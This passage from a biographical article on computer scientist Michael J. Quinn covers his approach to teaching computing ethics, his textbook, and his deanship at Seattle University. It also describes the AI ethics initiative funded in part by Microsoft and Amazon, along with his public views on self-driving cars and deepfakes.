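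The survey went out over email lists and 82% of respondents had taught computing ethics, so it probably underrepresents professors who would rather avoid the subject. Georgia Tech's *Surveys Show High Demand for Ethics in Computer Science Programs* lists some of their reasons: they never studied ethics themselves, they think technical material is more useful to job seekers, or they believe ethics brings politics into the classroom. Still, the results support half of Quinn's position, since hardly anyone wants computer scientists to hand the subject over, though most don't want them to teach it alone.

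There is less evidence about what students gain. In Harvard's pilot, 85% of students agreed that the guest lecture on ethics had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered, according to *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026). This suggests that computing students will listen to philosophers, but not that they will act differently at work. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found a weak association between having had ethics training and valuing it (a coefficient of 0.11). Training was more strongly associated (0.17) with techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can fix social problems, which most ethics teachers do not aim to encourage. The study did not distinguish between separate courses and embedded modules, and the correlations cannot show that the training caused either attitude.

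Nobody has yet shown that one format, or one kind of teacher, works better than another. Weichert and colleagues list the comparison as a question for future research. In the EDUCAUSE interview, Quinn later spoke approvingly of Seattle University's combined approach, which requires every student to take an ethics class and encourages professors in all disciplines to raise ethical issues.

### Role plays, essays and cases

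The most popular activity in Quinn's classes was a role play about the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator twice corrected a mistyped setting faster than the software could register the change. Two patients received massive overdoses and died.

Quinn divided the class into six small groups. Three played the defendants, who were the technician who operated the machine, the hospital administration and the programmer who wrote the code. The other three were "moral prosecutors", each explaining why one of the defendants was morally responsible for the deaths. The groups prepared for 15 to 20 minutes and then presented their cases. Sometimes he kept a few students back as a jury to divide the responsibility among the defendants. A group defending the technician might say that the machine had shown only an unexplained error code, and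 her prosecutors might reply that she should have stopped treatment when she saw it.

The exercise gets many students talking at once and makes them argue for a position they did not choose. It lacks a role for the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, so a jury that blames the company for poor testing has to put that blame on the programmer or leave it out.

Ordinary debates were much less popular because students were not used to rebutting each other. Quinn found they worked best when class opinion was evenly split. If students felt too strongly to argue well, he suggested having them argue against their own view. He also wrote the main points on the board, partly so that quieter students could see that someone had listened to them.

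For a typical term paper, students chose an ethical issue in information technology and analyzed it first with a consequentialist theory, which judges an action by its results, and then with a nonconsequentialist one, which looks to something else, such as duties or rights. They had to finish by taking a side, even when both sides had good arguments. Quinn based his account of what worked on his teaching experience and cited studies of guided discussion in support, but he did not compare his students with a class taught differently.

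In *Case-based analysis*, Quinn (2006) offered a method for judging a new moral case by comparing it with similar cases whose answers are clear. He called this method "bottom-up", in contrast to "top-down" methods such as utilitarianism, where students apply a general principle to the case. He demonstrated case-based analysis on three cases, one each from Internet etiquette, intellectual property and privacy.

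Another privacy case can show how the comparison works. The University of Virginia class handout *CS290/390* (February 2006) adapts cases from the second edition of Quinn's textbook. One concerns a system administrator's access to an employee's files while installing software on the employee's office computer. Suppose the administrator reads private letters stored there. Almost everyone would agree that a plumber who comes to fix a sink should not read the letters in the owner's desk, and that a manager may open a company filing cabinet to find an invoice.

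Like the plumber, the administrator has permission to enter for only one purpose, but the employer owns the computer, as in the manager's case. Students have to decide which similarity matters more, and changing the facts helps them do so. The case would be closer to the filing cabinet if the company had told its staff that it inspects their files, and closer to the plumber if the administrator had searched folders unrelated to the installation.

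Students can do this without first deciding which ethical theory is correct. But their answer depends on which clear cases they start from. A student who thinks only of the filing cabinet, for example, will probably excuse the administrator. The criticism that context-by-context teaching lacks a general framework applies here too.

Quinn was adapting casuistry, an old tradition of reasoning from one case to the next. Coleman argues in *Casuistry and computer ethics* that casuistry describes computer ethicists' actual reasoning better than other accounts do. An earlier curriculum project had also treated examples and analogies as central to ethical reasoning, and its report, *Consequences of Computing*, recommended concentrated courses as the best place to practice such reasoning. This recommendation supports Quinn's preference for a separate class.

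### The textbook

*Ethics for the Information Age* takes the top-down approach. It opens with a history of computing and then introduces ethics. In the eighth edition (2020), Quinn gives the arguments for and against nine ethical theories before discussing networked communications, intellectual property, privacy, security, the reliability of computer systems, professional ethics, and work and wealth. An appendix new to that edition covers logical fallacies and the structure of arguments, which is relevant to Quinn's complaint that undirected discussions turn into a string of "I think" statements.

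The publisher markets the book to business and philosophy departments as well as computer science, and Quinn assumes only that readers have some experience with computers and the Internet. Instructors can therefore use the book without sharing his view of who should teach the subject. The sixth edition has an interview after every chapter. For the ethics chapter, Quinn chose James Moor, whose defense of teaching values he had used in 2006.

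New editions have kept the book up to date with current events. Network security was in chapter 6 of the third edition, which the University of Oregon's *CIS 490/590 Computer Ethics* (2010) assigned. By the sixth edition it had moved to chapter 7, after a separate chapter on privacy and the government. The eighth edition added coverage of self-driving car accidents, some of them fatal, foreign interference in the 2016 US election, and police access to phone location records without a warrant.

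More than 125 colleges and universities used the eighth edition, according to a short biography of Quinn from the nonprofit AI and Faith. The biography does not name them or explain how they were counted. The courses in Virginia and Oregon show that other universities used his material early on, but they are too few to test the figure.

The ninth edition came out in March 2024 with a 2025 copyright date. Quinn added material on generative AI and ChatGPT, the effects of COVID-19, and the role of social media in protests. He aligned the new content with a draft of the 2023 curriculum guidelines. The ten chapter titles are the same as in the eighth edition, so generative AI has no chapter of its own. A month before publication, in the instructor webinar *Teaching Students about Algorithmic Bias and Fairness*, Quinn (2024) explained how to show students why it is hard to build systems that make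 fair decisions.

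## Dean at Seattle University and public statements on AI ethics

In 2007 Quinn left Oregon State, where he had headed the computer science department, to become dean of the College of Science and Engineering at Seattle University, a Jesuit university. He retired in 2022 after 15 years as dean, which the provost, Shane Martin, confirmed in *New Hires Signal Significant Strategic Changes for Seattle U*, an article in the student newspaper, the Seattle Spectator. Amit Shukla, from Miami University in Ohio, succeeded him. The public record of these years consists mostly of head counts and gifts, because a dean hires staff, manages budgets and raises money.

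### Growth of the college

Quinn said in the Seattle Spectator's *Honoring Seattle University's 2021-2022 Retirees* (2022) that he was proudest of the faculty and staff who had joined the college, whose number had "grown from 70 to 100".

Enrollment grew faster than staff. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported in 2021 that the college's enrollment had risen 60% over the past decade. The college had about 1,300 students in 2019, according to the Seattle Spectator (2019), so it would have had roughly 800 ten years earlier. By Quinn's figures, staff grew by 43% over a longer period, which suggests that each professor had more students by the end. But his numbers were round, and it isn't clear how many of the 100 staff were teachers.

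Much of the increase was in computer science. GeekWire reported that enrollment there quadrupled after 2009, and by 2019 computer science and related subjects had 400 students. On those figures, these subjects accounted for around 300 of the 500 students the college gained.

The university supplied nearly all of these numbers while it was raising money for a new building, so it had a reason to present the college as growing fast. The figures are probably accurate, since enrollment is easy to count, but they are weak evidence of what Quinn achieved. Computer science was booming at universities across the country in the 2010s, and Seattle's technology companies were hiring large numbers of graduates. Nobody seems to have compared the college with similar ones nearby, which would be necessary to credit the dean with the growth.

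### The Sinegal Center and Amazon

Quinn worked on the design, fundraising and construction of the Jim and Janet Sinegal Center for Science and Innovation, which opened in 2021. The five-story, 111,000-square-foot building houses biology, chemistry and computer science. GeekWire reported its cost as $100 million, while the Spectator reported $115 million, plus $20 million for renovating the existing engineering building.

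Most of the money came from private donors, according to Seattle University's *Groundbreaking*. Costco co-founder Jim Sinegal had chaired the university's board and co-chaired its $275 million fundraising campaign. An anonymous donor gave $30 million, of which $10 million went to scholarships and the rest to the center and other science and health teaching, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Seattle University receives two donations totaling $42 million*. The university listed gifts of $3 million each from Amazon and Microsoft. These were small shares of the total, but the building has an Amazon Computer Science Project Center and a Microsoft Café.

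When Amazon announced its gift in May 2019, Quinn said the center would let computer science and closely related subjects grow from 400 students to 600, GeekWire reported. Chain Store Age's *Amazon donates to university STEM center* (2019) gives 2025 as the deadline for this growth. GeekWire's 2021 article repeated the figure of 600 without mentioning computer science, so it looks like a target for the whole college, which already had more than twice that many students.

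It is unclear whether computer science reached 600 students. The forecast for the whole college was 1,600 students by 2026. After the new building was in use, Seattle University advertised for a dean and put the college's enrollment at "more than 1,300". The advertisement is undated, but if it is recent, the college has hardly grown since 2019.

Some students protested against the university's decision to accept Amazon's gift when Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services, spoke to students on campus on May 13, 2019. Amazon's critics objected to its sale of Rekognition, a facial recognition program, to police forces and to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants. Asked about ICE, Jassy said the agency was not breaking Amazon's terms of service and that its use of the program was therefore ethical. That argument relies on the seller's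 own rules to settle the moral question, which the critics disputed. Jassy added that Rekognition had helped to find missing children and that there had been no reports of police misusing it.

Quinn did not mention Rekognition in the comments the Spectator printed. He described the gift as an endorsement of the university's teaching and said the extra space would allow more students to major in computer science.

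Quinn secured further support from Amazon after it hired Roshanak Roshandel, the chair of his computer science department, in December 2020. She had already spent a sabbatical year with the company. Quinn and the university's fundraising office asked Amazon to pay for an endowed chair, a permanently funded post, for her successor, and Amazon agreed. In an email obtained by GeekWire, Quinn put the gift at $3 million, a figure neither side would confirm. He also quoted Drew Herdener, an Amazon vice president and university trustee, as calling the request "a golden opportunity" for Amazon to raise the department's profile.

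This was good for the college because an endowed chair helps attract strong candidates. It also left the department dependent on a company that recruited its graduates, had just recruited its head and had an executive on the university's board.

### Microsoft and the ethics initiative

The university's ethics initiative came out of the same fundraising. In August 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, met university administrators, and the company promised $2.5 million toward the building. The main account of the meeting is Melissa Hellmann's February 2020 article in The Seattle Times, *Seattle University launches public course to bring the ethics of artificial intelligence*. Quinn told her that the conversation soon became a long discussion of ethical issues in AI, such as the accountability of technology companies and their workers. Microsoft promised another $500,000 at the meeting for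 work on ethics and technology. The two sums add up to the $3 million the university credited to Microsoft, so the company's gift for the building was probably $2.5 million.

Quinn became executive director of the new program, the Initiative in Ethics and Transformative Technologies. The $500,000 was to help pay for a faculty director and for graduate assistants who would build a website on moral questions about AI. Quinn called the program a "natural opportunity to jump at" because his college already required an ethics course for graduation. Staff and faculty had also recently started a book club on ethics and technology.

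The initiative's first large project was a free online course, "AI Ethics for Business". Chimenti (2020), in *SeattleU and Microsoft launch a New Online Free Course in Ethics*, wrote that Quinn "spearheaded" the effort. Three others wrote the course: Nathan Colaner, a philosopher who taught in the business school; Mark Chinen, a law professor; and Tracy Ann Kosa, who taught business and law part-time. Kosa was also a senior director at Google, according to AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics Courses Launched by Founding Experts*. Quinn had long argued that computer scientists should teach ethics to computing students, but this course was for managers deciding how to use AI.

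The three authors first taught it as a summer course for business leaders and put it online in February 2020. The self-paced course took six to eight hours and had a quiz after each module. Businesses could then pay for in-person workshops. The material covered the meaning of ethics in AI, principles that nonprofits and technology companies had proposed, and the effects of AI on different occupations.

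In a case study on facial recognition, students compared uses such as surveillance and identification and considered how to regulate them. The uses carry different risks. A phone that identifies its owner compares one face with one stored picture, and a mistake is usually only inconvenient. A surveillance camera may compare every passer-by with a list of suspects. If it wrongly matches one person in a thousand, a station with 50,000 daily passengers will have 50 false alarms a day, and the police may stop some of those people. The case study also drew on research showing that facial-analysis systems made more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, so the mistakes would affect some groups more than others.

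The course was available until September 2021, according to Colaner's *Curriculum Vitae*. There seems to be no record of how many people finished it or whether it affected their decisions at work.

Microsoft's funding of the course raises a difficulty because the company sells AI and has a large stake in how governments regulate it, and the course taught managers how to think about both. A funder can have influence without censoring anything, because it chooses whom to support, and people who hope for a second grant may avoid embarrassing it. Microsoft already knew Colaner's teaching, having sponsored his online course "Ethics and Law in Data Analytics" from 2017. A course that includes companies' own principles could also give managers the impression that voluntary rules are enough.

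The initiative's leaders publicly called for stricter regulation of some AI products. Instructors from the university also advised Washington state senator Joe Nguyen on a bill that would have required government agencies to report on the automated systems they used to make decisions. Most of this concerned other companies' products or the government's own conduct. The facial recognition case came closer to Microsoft's business, because Microsoft also sold such software. There is no sign that Microsoft controlled the content, but the terms of the grant do not appear to be public, so subtler influence is hard to rule out. The campus protest was about Amazon's gift, and Microsoft's ethics funding does not seem to have provoked a similar one.

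### What Quinn said about AI

Quinn told Hellmann that many people who work in technology never had to take a philosophy or ethics course, and that this contributed to blind spots in what they developed. Mind Matters (2020) reprinted the passage the same month. Hellmann's article then lists examples of broken public trust, including government agencies that scanned license photos without consent and Alexa workers who listened to customers' voice commands. It is unclear whether Quinn or Hellmann chose them.

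The claim about blind spots is plausible but hard to test. All 50 accredited computer science departments in Quinn's 2005 survey taught some ethics, although many people in the industry studied something else or attended other programs. He gave a fuller explanation in the EDUCAUSE interview a year later, listing excuses that busy people make, such as "If we don't do it, someone else will." An ethics course might help an engineer recognize that as an excuse, but it would not remove the competition that makes it tempting.

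He also told Hellmann that people were starting to worry about what AI meant for their privacy, safety and employment. He thought universities should help the public and legislators find a middle ground between advancing the technology and protecting basic human rights.

Quinn and Colaner disagreed somewhat about why regulation was weak. Colaner told Hellmann that AI was developing faster than legislation. In the EDUCAUSE interview, Quinn rejected that explanation in the case of self-driving cars. He said politicians seemed more interested in attracting new industries and well-paid jobs than in public safety. He added that a more charitable explanation was that they might be misjudging how many accidents people would tolerate from machines.

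An elected official once told Quinn that governments should allow self-driving cars if they had a lower accident rate than human drivers. Quinn accepted that this made sense on a strictly utilitarian view, but thought it ignored people's distrust of automation. He said that about 100 people die on US roads on an average day, and the public accepts it. If computers drove every car and 50 people died each day, he expected an outcry against the manufacturers and the politicians who had failed to regulate them.

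Fifty fewer deaths a day would save more than 18,000 lives a year, a strong point in the official's favor. Quinn's reply is a prediction about public opinion. A utilitarian could agree with it and still think that politicians should explain the numbers instead of giving in to the outcry. To make it a moral objection, Quinn would need another premise, for example that people may refuse a risk nobody asked them to accept, even if it is smaller than the old one. His complaint about companies testing cars on public roads is stronger, because the accident rate of an experimental car is uncertain.

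In February 2020, Quinn and Colaner made a more detailed argument about designers' responsibility in *Deepfakes and the Value-Neutrality Thesis*. A deepfake is a video or image that software has altered to show someone else. The creator of FakeApp, a program for making them, had said it was wrong to condemn the technology itself because people could use it for good or bad purposes.

Quinn and Colaner distinguished two versions of this defense. They rejected the first, that all technology is morally neutral, because it would free designers from any responsibility to think about misuse. For the second, that some technologies are neutral, they proposed a minimum test that the potential benefits be comparable to the potential harms. They thought deepfakes clearly failed this test because the benefits were mainly in entertainment, while the harms included nonconsensual pornography, fabricated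 news and doubt about genuine recordings. They held the makers of the tools morally responsible for the damage and called for strict regulation.

Their answer to the first version is weak, since a belief can give designers a convenient excuse and still be true. The test is more useful, but it relies on a forecast, and they said little about possible benefits beyond entertainment. Their practical advice does not depend on the test. They wanted the designers of any technology to plan for its misuse, and thought that for AI this was perhaps the rule most likely to "keep civilization intact".

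That phrase is the closest Quinn seems to have come to discussing catastrophic risk from AI. He does not appear to have commented publicly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In the EDUCAUSE interview, Colaner, not Quinn, warned of an existential threat from algorithms that nobody could understand or control. Quinn's later public work on AI has mostly been teaching material, including the 2024 edition of *Ethics for the Information Age*.

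Quinn has also been an adviser to AI and Faith, a nonprofit that brings religious perspectives to AI ethics, since September 2019, according to its *Michael J. Quinn* page. AI and Faith announced that Seattle University had joined through the ethics initiative as the nonprofit's eighth institutional partner.

### The initiative after Quinn

When Quinn retired, he left both the deanship and the initiative. Colaner, the initiative's managing director since 2020, stayed until 2024. That July, Seattle University announced Onur Bakiner as director of what it now calls the Technology Ethics Initiative. Bakiner is a political scientist who studies AI governance and later earned a master's degree in computer science at Seattle University. Nancy and Chuck Porter now fund the initiative, according to Seattle University's *About the Technology Ethics Initiative* page, which does not list Microsoft as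 a funder.

Bakiner has been more explicit than Quinn about the limits of voluntary action by companies. In Seattle University's *Getting AI Right* (April 2026), he compares technical safeguards, business self-regulation and law. He considers law the most promising because the other two work only if companies are willing and able to apply them at scale, sometimes at the cost of revenue. He regards the European Union's AI Act as a useful but flawed example.

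The initiative's main activity is now an annual conference, which began in 2023. It covered AI in health care in 2024 and law and policy in 2025. Bakiner told Allende (2026), in *A Focus on Tech, Energy and Security*, that the purpose was to bring together academia, industry, nonprofits and government, which he said rarely talk to each other. In December 2025 the initiative partnered with Society + Technology, a similar program at the University of Washington.

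The fourth conference, on May 15, 2026, covered technology, energy and security. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, gave the keynote, according to Seattle University's *Ethics and Tech Conference 2026*. The speakers on the program included Ryan Molyneaux, who manages security and AI safety programs at Microsoft.
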